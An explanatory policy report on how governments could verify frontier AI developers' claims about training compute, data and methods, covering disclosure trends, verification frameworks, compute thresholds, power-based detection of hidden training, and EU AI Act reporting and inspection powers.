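# Government-backed verification of frontier AI training claims, and the part policy labs play in designing it

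## What training claims are and why governments want them checked

A training claim is a statement by an AI developer or a state about how it trained a model. The claim can be about the amount of computing, the data, the code or the data centre used, or it can be that a certain kind of training never took place. Verification means checking the claim with evidence that does not depend on trusting whoever made it. Governments care most about claims concerning frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Some governments now require developers to report facts about training, and some run public institutes that test finished models. No government yet certifies how a developer trained a frontier model, and most methods for doing so are still pilots or proposals.

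### How developers train a frontier model

A frontier AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Training is the computation that sets the weights, and developers do it in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers and data workers first collect raw material from across the internet, clean it, filter out duplicates and harmful content, and convert the rest into a format a model can learn from.

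Pretraining comes next, starting with weights that are close to random. Training code feeds the model a piece of text, the model predicts what follows, and the code measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this step over an enormous body of text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the same report. A run of that size would take close to 8,000 years on one chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about a month on 100,000 of them.

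In post-training, the developer then trains the model further on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, such as answers that people have written or graded, or tasks whose results a program can check. In *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online reports that developers increasingly rely on this stage to make models more capable. The stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different ones. So a developer can truthfully report the size of its pretraining run and still leave out the work that gave the model its most worrying skills.

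### What outsiders can see

Anyone with an account can put questions to a model and read its answers, but outsiders can see little else. Most of the leading developers keep their weights, code and data private. Others publish the weights and call the model open, but Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable releases of this kind for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that included its data recipe. Full disclosure is possible, as Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. Published weights give outsiders the result of training but only scattered clues about how the developer trained the model.

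The size of a training run is a simpler fact. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) point out that AI companies already track their computing use and argue that the companies should have to publish it. The European Union and California require summaries of the data used to train a model. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) objects that such summaries leave out the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset.

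Disclosure has recently got worse. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and their colleagues scored developers out of 100 on what they make public, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators in 2025 and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies did become less open. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta issued no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google issued its report for Gemini 2.5 late. The index also measures only how much a company discloses, not whether it is true, so a developer could publish every figure the scorers look for even if some were invented.

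### Reporting, testing and verifying

In June 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, whose scientists advise the Secretary-General, published a short brief called *Verification of Frontier AI*. It gives the scientists' own views, not the UN's. The brief defines verification in general as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". For frontier AI, it applies the word to claims about a training run, safety tests and their results, the uses of a finished model, and the size and speed of the computing resources behind it. It adds that the check must not compromise the system's security or expose proprietary information, which generally rules out proving a claim by handing over the files.

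The definition is broad, and people often conflate three separate activities. Suppose a developer says it trained a model using less than 10^26 FLOP and no texts about dangerous pathogens.

- Reporting: the developer files the statement with a ministry. The ministry now has a number and a sentence, and perhaps grounds for a penalty if they turn out to be false, but no way of telling whether they are.
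- Testing: a public institute questions the finished model about pathogens and gets nothing useful. The institute has learned how the model responds to those questions. It has not learned what the model read, because post-training can teach a model to refuse to share what it knows. Nor has it learned much about compute, since two developers can reach the same ability with very different amounts.
- Verifying: an examiner obtains evidence from the run itself, such as logs from the chips, a record of the data that went in and copies of the weights from along the way, together with some reason to believe that the developer did not make these up afterwards.

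The Board says that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. It is also cautious about claims concerning a model's inner workings, because interpretability, the study of those workings, cannot yet establish them reliably for another party. It judges that the amount of computing, its split between training and inference (running a finished model to produce answers), the location of the chips, the origin of training data, and whether a developer followed its declared safety procedures can all be verified now or soon. It names four ways to do this: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, mechanisms in the hardware, and legal protection for employees who vouch for or contradict their employer.

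The Board puts checks on computing first because frontier training requires it and large clusters of chips are harder to hide than data or algorithms. A state can also count chips and withhold them, which it can hardly do with a file that anyone can copy. Supply is concentrated too, with one company, TSMC, making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Under one scheme in the brief, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the computing would confirm the notice before granting access.

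The Board considers that scheme technically feasible and sets aside its political difficulties. It is warier of hardware checks that rely on tracking chips' location or shipment, because a developer can get around them by renting capacity in another country. Its experts disagreed widely about mechanisms inside the chips, and the brief contains no experiment that would settle the question. Optimists estimated that production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought the mechanisms would never work between rival states.

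### Why the best evidence is the hardest to get

Developers guard most closely the records that would settle a training claim. Anyone who copies the weights has the product, and the training code contains the methods that give a company its lead over competitors. The dataset is the result of years of collection and filtering, and sometimes includes material that could lead to a lawsuit. Claims that something is absent are the hardest to check, because confirming that a dataset contains no texts on pathogens requires a person or a program to go through all of it.

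Ben Harack of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, writes in *AI Verification* (2026) that governments also fear that what they reveal will help a rival find weaknesses in their industry or armed forces. The UN scientists describe a "transparency-security tradeoff" and note that even the location or capacity of a data centre may give away other strategic information.

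Harack calls the party making a claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier. The verifier has secrets too. Testing whether a model understands biological weapons requires questions that are themselves dangerous, and a prover who sees them beforehand can train the model to pass the test and change nothing else.

Using human inspectors, as nuclear arms control does, solves only part of this problem, because inspectors remember what they see. Harack proposes checking the private data with a program instead. Both sides read the program before it runs, and it releases only the agreed result. Harack thinks existing chips can do this well enough for commercial models but not for state secrets. They weren't designed to withstand a determined attack by a great power, so the method is weakest between rival states, where an international agreement would most need it.

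### Why governments want the check, and "Pacing the Frontier"

Governments want training claims checked partly for ordinary regulatory reasons. A rule that nobody can check favours whoever breaks it quietly, and Harack argues that companies have an interest in a level playing field because a disaster at one could bring down the rest. For agreements between states, the UN scientists expect verification to detect breaches, deter them, and let parties that comply show that they do.

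A more urgent reason came from inside the industry on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later 1,171. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, two of its co-founders; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, who leads work on AI safety at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. The Thai news service RYT9 (2026) reported that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the project.

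The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" necessary "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI systems doing the research that produces the next AI systems. They wanted a slowdown to be possible, but did not ask anyone to stop or to slow down at once. Their request is narrower than ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), suggests.

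They say the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and society might need more time. But they argue that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, because whoever does so loses ground to competitors who carry on. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went further in a personal comment, saying that no single actor is willing to stop by itself.

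The statement does not mention verification, but its argument implies the need for it, since a promise to slow down means little to a rival who cannot see whether anyone is keeping it. Two months later, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company admit outside evaluators to examine training pipelines as well as finished models, and called this the key step for making any such commitment verifiable. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added speed limits on AI that improves itself to a list of principles for legislation. Such limits apply to the development process, so no government could enforce them by testing finished models alone.

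The first official reactions supported what the signatories had written about competition. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because he sees AI as a contest with China, and that he and his allies dismissed the companies' warnings as overblown or self-serving. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, accused the American companies of fearmongering. Washington did obtain a voluntary accord on outside audits at the end of September, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described as self-regulation.

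### The parties and their interests

A verification programme needs the cooperation of organisations that want different things from it.

| Party | Its part | What it wants | What it fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Makes the claim and holds most of the evidence | Credit with customers and regulators; proof that rivals keep the same rules | Rivals or spies who obtain its weights, data or methods |
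| Data-centre operator | Runs the chips and knows who used them, and for how long | To sell capacity under rules that bind its competitors too | Customers who move to a country that asks fewer questions |
| Chip maker | Builds the hardware that could produce evidence | Sales in as many countries as possible | Buyers who suspect a hidden backdoor |
| Regulator | Sets the rule and demands the evidence | Facts firm enough to act on | False reports, and rules that hold back only its own industry |
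| Public institute | Tests models and develops methods for the state | Deeper access to models and training records | Developers who stop cooperating; leaks of its test questions |
| External auditor | Checks a developer's claims and practices on site or through special access | Access like an employee's and freedom to publish | Losing that access after an unwelcome finding |
| Policy lab | Works out technical and legal designs for policymakers | Rules that somebody can actually check | Agreements that arrive before the tools do |

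One company can hold several of these roles. Google develops models, runs data centres and designs chips, so a scheme that relies on the operator to confirm the developer's reports would have Google confirming its own. A government that regulates developers at home becomes a prover when it deals with other states, and then it fears exposure as a developer does. Cooperation can also lapse where no law requires it. White reported that in September 2026 Anthropic decided not to submit its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body.

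## Turning a policy goal into a claim that can be checked

An examiner cannot check an aim such as "no dangerous training" because it leaves open which training is dangerous, how much of it matters and over what period. Two governments can sign up to it and later disagree about whether a company broke it. To make the aim checkable, negotiators have to replace it with a narrower statement that evidence could prove false.

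Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in the 1970s. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a paper from NPEC, a US think tank on nuclear proliferation, says that four terms in the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) stated objective needed numbers: how much material counts as significant, how quickly inspectors should detect a loss, the probability of detecting it, and the probability of a false alarm. An advisory group proposed values in 1977, which the agency accepted as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. Governments have not agreed on equivalent values for AI.

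A narrower aim may not address the original danger. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper written mostly at the US research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that an examiner can confirm that a model was trained with fewer than a given number of operations without learning whether that limit deals with the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do in its guide to verification, *Summary* (2026).

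### Eight things to settle

A government that let companies run existing models but restricted new training would need a claim like "this cluster ran only inference during the reporting period". The operator's word is not enough because, as MIRI notes, most chips that run AI can also train it. The table shows one way to complete the claim, using invented figures where the choice is political.

| Part | What negotiators must settle | One answer for this claim |
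|---|---|---|
| Object | Which machines, and what counts as inference | Every AI chip at one named site; inference means producing outputs with weights that stay fixed |
| Period | When the claim starts and ends | 1 to 30 June, with no gaps |
| Quantity | What the examiner measures | The share of the chips' peak power that goes to training |
| Threshold | How much is too much | Small training jobs may take up to a tenth; any larger run breaks the rule |
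| Permitted error | How often the test may accuse an honest site or miss a cheat | One honest day in 1,000; one large run in 20 |
| Evidence | What the operator must supply or allow | Readings from a power meter that the verifier owns, plus a log of jobs |
| Who sees it | Which people or programs read the evidence | The verifier reads the meter; a program that both sides have approved reads the log |
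| Failure | What breaks the claim | A training pattern the operator cannot explain within 14 days, a gap in the readings, or refused access |

The definition of inference matters because, as Baker and colleagues observe, developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, and writing that text is inference. A site could spend all of June producing training material for a model elsewhere, and the claim would still be true. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules as models gain more of their ability from computing done while they answer. Yet many proposals for governing AI chips implicitly depend on someone being able to tell the two apart, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026).

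The permitted error needs a unit of time. Training draws power in a fairly regular cycle of about one second, because the chips calculate together and then exchange results; inference has no such regular cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that detects this cycle. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their detector caught at least 96 per cent of runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five-minute window. But a day has 288 such windows, so an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. They therefore combined the windows into a single decision about the whole day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, and three of 2,000 simulated honest days raised an alarm.

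These figures come from simulated power readings, and Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the detector on a real facility. They also expect some innocent loads to trigger it. A chip's own power management can produce a similar rhythm, and so can jobs that run a model over a large batch of text. The last row of the table therefore includes time for the operator to explain.

### What would prove each kind of claim false

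Most training claims belong to one of five families, and each family fails in its own way.

An examiner can disprove a compute claim such as "this model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train" by finding enough additional operations that went into the same model. These could come from post-training, or from an older model whose weights the developer used as a starting point, so the rule has to state which stages count. A compute total also omits much about a run, since two runs of equal size can use entirely different data. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a post on an online forum, argues that checking only total training FLOP, or only the split between training and inference, will not be enough.

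Claims about data and code are far more detailed. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer would declare: the datasets and how it sampled them, the training scripts, the software environment, settings such as the learning rate, the type of chip, and the start and end times. The developer signs the list and ties it to a fingerprint of the finished model, so that nobody can attach the list to a different model. The signature shows who made the claim, but the list could still be false. An examiner could refute the claim by rerunning part of the training from the declared inputs and getting a result too far from the recorded one, or by finding a forbidden document in the data.

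It remains difficult to verify that a developer did not train on certain data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, present a method for checking whether specific data were included in a training run or excluded from it. They tested it on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters (weights), which is small by frontier standards. However, a rule against "texts about dangerous pathogens" covers a category, so somebody must first decide which documents belong to it. Baker and colleagues think their methods could verify a rule about 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it, because a small amount of computing would be enough to break the stricter rule. Other claims depend on facts that are not in the files. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds that it is difficult for regulators to verify that a developer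 had licences for everything it used, and suggests they may have to wait for complaints from the owners.

An inference-only claim fails if the examiner finds a large training run at the site, or a new set of weights that no declared run elsewhere can account for.

Other rules would require a developer to pass a test before training continues. A developer that says it complied is claiming three things: it tested the right model, the model passed, and training resumed only afterwards. Logs showing that training resumed before the result would refute the claim, as would a mismatch between the fingerprints of the tested weights and the weights from which training resumed. Baker and colleagues suggest testing at regular intervals of training compute. A false compute figure would then also put the tests at the wrong points.

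A single chip in the wrong place refutes a claim about where chips are, provided the claim gives the place precisely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board distinguishes coarse from fine location. A claim that chips are in a certain country can remain true after they move to another building there, even though a claim naming the original building would become false.

### Four subgoals and six layers

A set of true claims can still mislead if it leaves something out. The IAEA therefore checks both that a state's declarations are correct and that they are complete. Baker and colleagues started from that division and arrived at four subgoals for AI, which they apply only to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months:

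- Declared uses are accurate. The developer really did train the model with the data and code it listed.
- Declared uses comply. An honest declaration can still describe something the rules forbid.
- Declared clusters hide no other large use. The listed jobs account for nearly all the work the chips did.
- No undeclared clusters exist. Nobody has a secret data centre, or a large number of chips scattered over many sites.

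If all four subgoals are met, every large use of AI chips complies with the rules. If one is poorly verified, a state that wants to cheat will exploit it. Suppose examiners have a 90 per cent chance of exposing a false declaration but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre. The state will build the data centre, and the scheme will catch it about 20 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues add that a state could commit a small violation under each of several subgoals, none large enough to count by itself. They suggest leaving a margin by setting the limit for each subgoal below the overall one.

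The subgoals make it easier to see how much a particular technology offers. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would fingerprint all data entering and leaving a data centre. It would help an examiner check whether the operator's declaration of the jobs run at that site is accurate and complete. The researchers state that they do not address whether those jobs comply with the rules, or whether the operator has another data centre elsewhere.

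Narrower rules require less verification. To enforce a cap on the number of chips a company owns, a verifier only has to look for undeclared clusters, because it doesn't matter what the chips are used for. A rule that a company must run a certain test or serve a certain model requires only accurate declarations. A ban is harder to verify, because the forbidden work could have happened on any unaccounted-for chip.

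Baker and colleagues then describe six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the AI chips, which would record what the chips did. Two use separate equipment: network taps that copy data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer is a set of similar methods that together cover all four subgoals, so in principle any one layer could be enough on its own.

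They want the layers to be independent so that one flaw cannot defeat them all. A hidden defect in a company's chips, for instance, could corrupt the records those chips produce, but it would not stop an engineer from reporting a violation. If three layers each miss a violation 30 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it in 2.7 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the same flaw causes every miss, three layers are no better than one. The layers also protect one another, because tampering with chips or sensors takes accomplices, any of whom could become a whistleblower.

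The six layers are not equally ready. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done, while whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. Those programmes and interviews depend on many people knowing what happened. Published credits name 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but such numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

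### Limits a thousand times apart

Proposals for international agreements differ widely on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU*, written for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory. Four would prohibit training above a strict limit: a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, a plan for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last column below assumes, as before, that a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

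| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Monitors or licenses training above | Chips that would reach the strict limit in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | About 1,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | About 10,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1 million |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1 million |

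The other four proposals, including the one by Baker and colleagues, focus on verification methods and do not specify the number. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, so the two lower limits would prohibit training at a scale companies have already exceeded. The two higher limits left room for larger runs.

Miotti would also limit a cluster's speed to 10^19 operations a second, and Aguirre would limit it to 10^20. At those speeds, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take about three years under Miotti's limit and about four months under Aguirre's. A verifier can check a speed limit by counting chips and their connections, without following any particular training run.

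The size of the limit affects whether anyone can enforce it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with the capacity of 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The strictest limit in the table would require inspectors to find sites smaller than satellites can reliably detect, and someone evading the limit could use fewer chips for longer. The 10,000 figure rests on one open study and assumes that nobody tries to conceal the site, so detection may be easier or harder in practice.

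Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden capacity will fail first as limits get lower, which they expect to happen because better algorithms achieve the same results with less computing. Al Ramiah's and Aguirre's proposals both set strict limits, but their comparison lists no method of finding hidden sites in either one.

### False alarms and missed violations

A test of a training claim can fail by rejecting an honest report or by accepting a false one. An exact test would avoid both errors, but one is rarely possible for training. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights end with different but equally valid results. An examiner who does not control for such differences has to allow some tolerance, and widening it to avoid rejecting honest reports makes it more likely that false ones will be accepted.

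Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many wrongful accusations. Suppose 1,000 operators each file an honest report every month, and the test wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest reports. About 10 operators would be wrongly accused each month, or 120 over a year. If 5 of the 1,000 reports were false and the test caught 96 per cent of false ones, it would flag about 5 cheats and 10 honest operators, so about two in three accusations would be wrong. A stricter standard of proof could cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, or about one wrongful accusation a month, but more cheats would escape unless the evidence also improved.

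*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97 per cent accuracy in using the power draw of a single chip to distinguish training, inference and other work. That is a strong result, but an accuracy figure combines false positives and false negatives, and a regulator needs to know the rate of each.

The chance of missing a violation also depends on how many records the examiner checks. If a fraction *p* of an operator's records is false and the examiner checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who falsifies one record in 1,000, however many records there are in total. If the operator falsifies only one in 10,000, the same number of checks has about a 27 per cent chance. The threshold and the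 permitted error therefore have to be set together.

Because false alarms are inevitable, Baker and colleagues recommend a series of increasingly severe responses. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then demand more intrusive access. It would ask the operator to switch off clusters during the investigation only in extreme cases. An operator can break the agreement by refusing to cooperate, even if nobody proves the original suspicion.

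### The hard case: limits on research

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted a way to slow automated AI research, but a limit on research is much harder to turn into a checkable claim than a limit on computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments might verify limits on research. Scher works at MIRI and is the lead author of the draft treaty with the strictest limit above. That treaty would ban some research as well as large training runs.

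The paper deliberately leaves open which research an agreement would ban, so there is still no specific claim to check. The amount of computing used does not provide a useful threshold either. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half of the innovations took less than the capacity of eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP, to develop. That is a thousandth of the strictest training limit, and Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Researchers also need larger experiments, which are easier to detect, because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one.

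Scher lists 28 mechanisms. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, five at the use of known chips, and three at keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. For secret projects, Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence work. Few people can advance the frontier, perhaps tens of thousands, and their work tends to leave notes and code behind. Both methods would work less well if AI systems took over the research, because a secret project would then need chips but very few people.

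One of the mechanisms yields something close to a checkable claim. Inspectors, or a program acting for them, would review the code of every training run on monitored clusters for methods that were unknown when the agreement began. The developer would claim that "this run used only known methods, or new ones irrelevant to frontier AI". The claim covers a specific run and period, the code provides evidence for checking it, and an unfamiliar algorithm would count against it. A group that made a secret discovery could not then exploit it on the largest known clusters.

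A group could still use a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. It could run experiments there, and run AI systems that devise the next ones, without the work appearing on a cluster that inspectors monitor. Scher is unsure how easily governments could verify limits on research.

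## Legal duties to report training and powers to check the reports

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to tell a regulator when a training run passes a threshold, to keep records of how they trained the model, and to answer questions about it. It does not limit the size of a run. Since 2 August 2026 the regulator has also been able to demand access to the model and to fine a developer that supplies false information. The laws of California and New York deal mainly with how companies manage catastrophic risk, while China's rules deal mainly with what the training data contains. In each case the developer gives the first account of a training run.

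### Which models the EU rules cover

*Article 88* of the Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, which it exercises through its AI Office. National authorities that need information about a model can ask the AI Office to request it for them, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The rules use two compute thresholds. The first is in the Commission's guidelines, which define a general-purpose model as one that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, according to *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, an announcement reprinted by PubAffairs Bruxelles. About 100 chips could do that much training in a month at the speed assumed in the earlier sections. Developers of these models must document the training and publish a summary of the training data.

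The second threshold is 10^25 FLOP, or about a month of training on 10,000 chips. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as posing systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The threshold applies to cumulative training compute, so dividing a run into stages does not bring a model below it.

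A developer that understates its compute may still face these duties, because the Commission can also decide to classify a model as posing systemic risk. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the compute used. Outsiders usually depend on the developer for these figures too.

Many people consider the 10^25 threshold too low, as the largest runs are probably more than ten times that size. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon cross it, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it but had received no commitment. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year.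 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The Commission can raise it without new legislation, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still gives 10^25.

A low threshold makes it easier to verify whether a frontier model exceeds it. A company that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP would have to hide nine-tenths of the compute to claim that it stayed below 10^25. If the threshold were 10^26, a small error or a convenient counting method could put the same model below it. The disadvantage is that the AI Office receives more notifications, including many about models no longer at the frontier.

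### What developers must report about training

| Document | What it contains about training | When the developer supplies it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that it will | The Commission |
| Technical documentation | Methods, data, compute, training time and energy | When an authority asks; the developer must keep it up to date | The AI Office and national authorities |
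| Training-data summary | A description of the content used, on an official template | The developer publishes it | Everyone |

The technical documentation comes closest to the detailed training claims described in the previous section. *Annex XI*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, lists the minimum contents. The developer must explain its training methods, its main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is meant to optimise. It must give the type, origin and number of data points, and say how it obtained, selected and filtered the data. It must also report how long training took and how much compute it used, for example in floating-point operations.

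These records stay with the company until an authority asks for them. Companies that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and certain other information do not have to prepare the records unless the model poses systemic risk.

An examiner could use the energy figure to check the compute figure, because a run that used far more electricity than its declared compute could explain would look suspicious. However, Annex XI allows a developer that does not know its energy consumption to estimate it from the compute it used, and the energy figure would then not be an independent check.

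In the Commission's text of the Act, Article 53 empowers the Commission to set methods for measuring and calculating compute and energy use, so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable". But LexisNexis lists energy reporting among the subjects the Commission de-prioritised for 2026.

The public summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests exercise their rights, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the template. It describes the data in general terms, so a reader cannot use it to establish that a particular text was absent.

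A developer can show that it meets its obligations by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and includes a standard form for the technical documentation. Signatories also agree to send the AI Office a report before releasing any model that poses systemic risk, describing the model's risks and what they have done about them. The developer writes this report, but the AI Office receives it without having to request it. Companies that do not sign must show that they comply in another adequate way.

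### One notification, from developer to regulator

Suppose that a company plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would occupy 30,000 chips for about a month.

1. The company reserves the chips and works out how much compute the run will use. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a passage from the Act's preamble, notes that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate compute in advance. The company therefore knows before training ends, and probably before it begins, that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP.
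2. Within two weeks of knowing this, it must notify the Commission. *Article 52*, in the Commission's text, requires it to include the information needed to demonstrate that the model meets the threshold. The company sends the file through EU SEND, an online platform that, according to the European Commission, protects the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of what it carries.
3. The AI Office reads the notification. It can check the arithmetic and ask whether 30,000 chips could do the declared work in the declared time, but it has no measurement of its own.
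4. The company may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.
5. The AI Office may ask for the technical documentation, and for more information if that leaves questions open.

The regulator has to rely on the developer's own figures at step 3. The company reports the number of chips, their speed, how busy they were and how long they ran, along with the total calculated from these figures. EU SEND can show who sent the file and that it arrived unaltered, but not whether the company counted every chip. At step 5 the AI Office receives more detail from the same company. The added detail can still expose a careless falsehood, because a company that invents one figure has to make many others agree with it.

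A company that reports using 3 × 10^25 FLOP has little reason to exaggerate, since notification brings extra duties. The more serious risk is a company that does the same training, declares 9 × 10^24 and notifies nobody. Article 52 lets the Commission classify an unnotified model when it "becomes aware" of one, but without a notification it depends on someone outside the Commission noticing a problem. The scientific panel that advises it on the Act can send formal alerts. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models.

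The reporting rules may also not cover models that a company never releases, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that it need not report a powerful model it uses only to design the next one, even though governments trying to slow automated AI research might most want to know about that model.

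### How far the Commission's powers reach

Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation and any additional information necessary to assess whether a developer has complied. The request must state its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The wording is broad enough to cover training logs, records of which jobs ran on which chips, or cloud computing invoices, if the Commission can explain why it needs them.

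Under Article 91, the Commission can demand records only from the developer. Records held by the data-centre operator or the chip supplier would be more independent evidence, since those companies did not write the notification, but the Commission would have to ask the developer for its copies.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate the model and may request access to it, including its source code.

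Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, examiners' access can include the model's weights, source code, hosting infrastructure, and everything else the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission may require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot see the test questions or how the examiners tested the model.

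The regulation is much less clear about evidence from training. It does not list training clusters, training logs or datasets among what examiners may see, and the infrastructure that hosts a finished model may be in a different building from the chips that trained it. However, the list is only illustrative, and a company's employees normally have access to training records, so the Commission could argue that employee-level access includes those records. A developer could reply that Article 92 provides for access to a model, not to the history of its development. The Commission could avoid that dispute by requesting the records under Article 91, but the developer would then choose which files to send, instead of examiners finding them.

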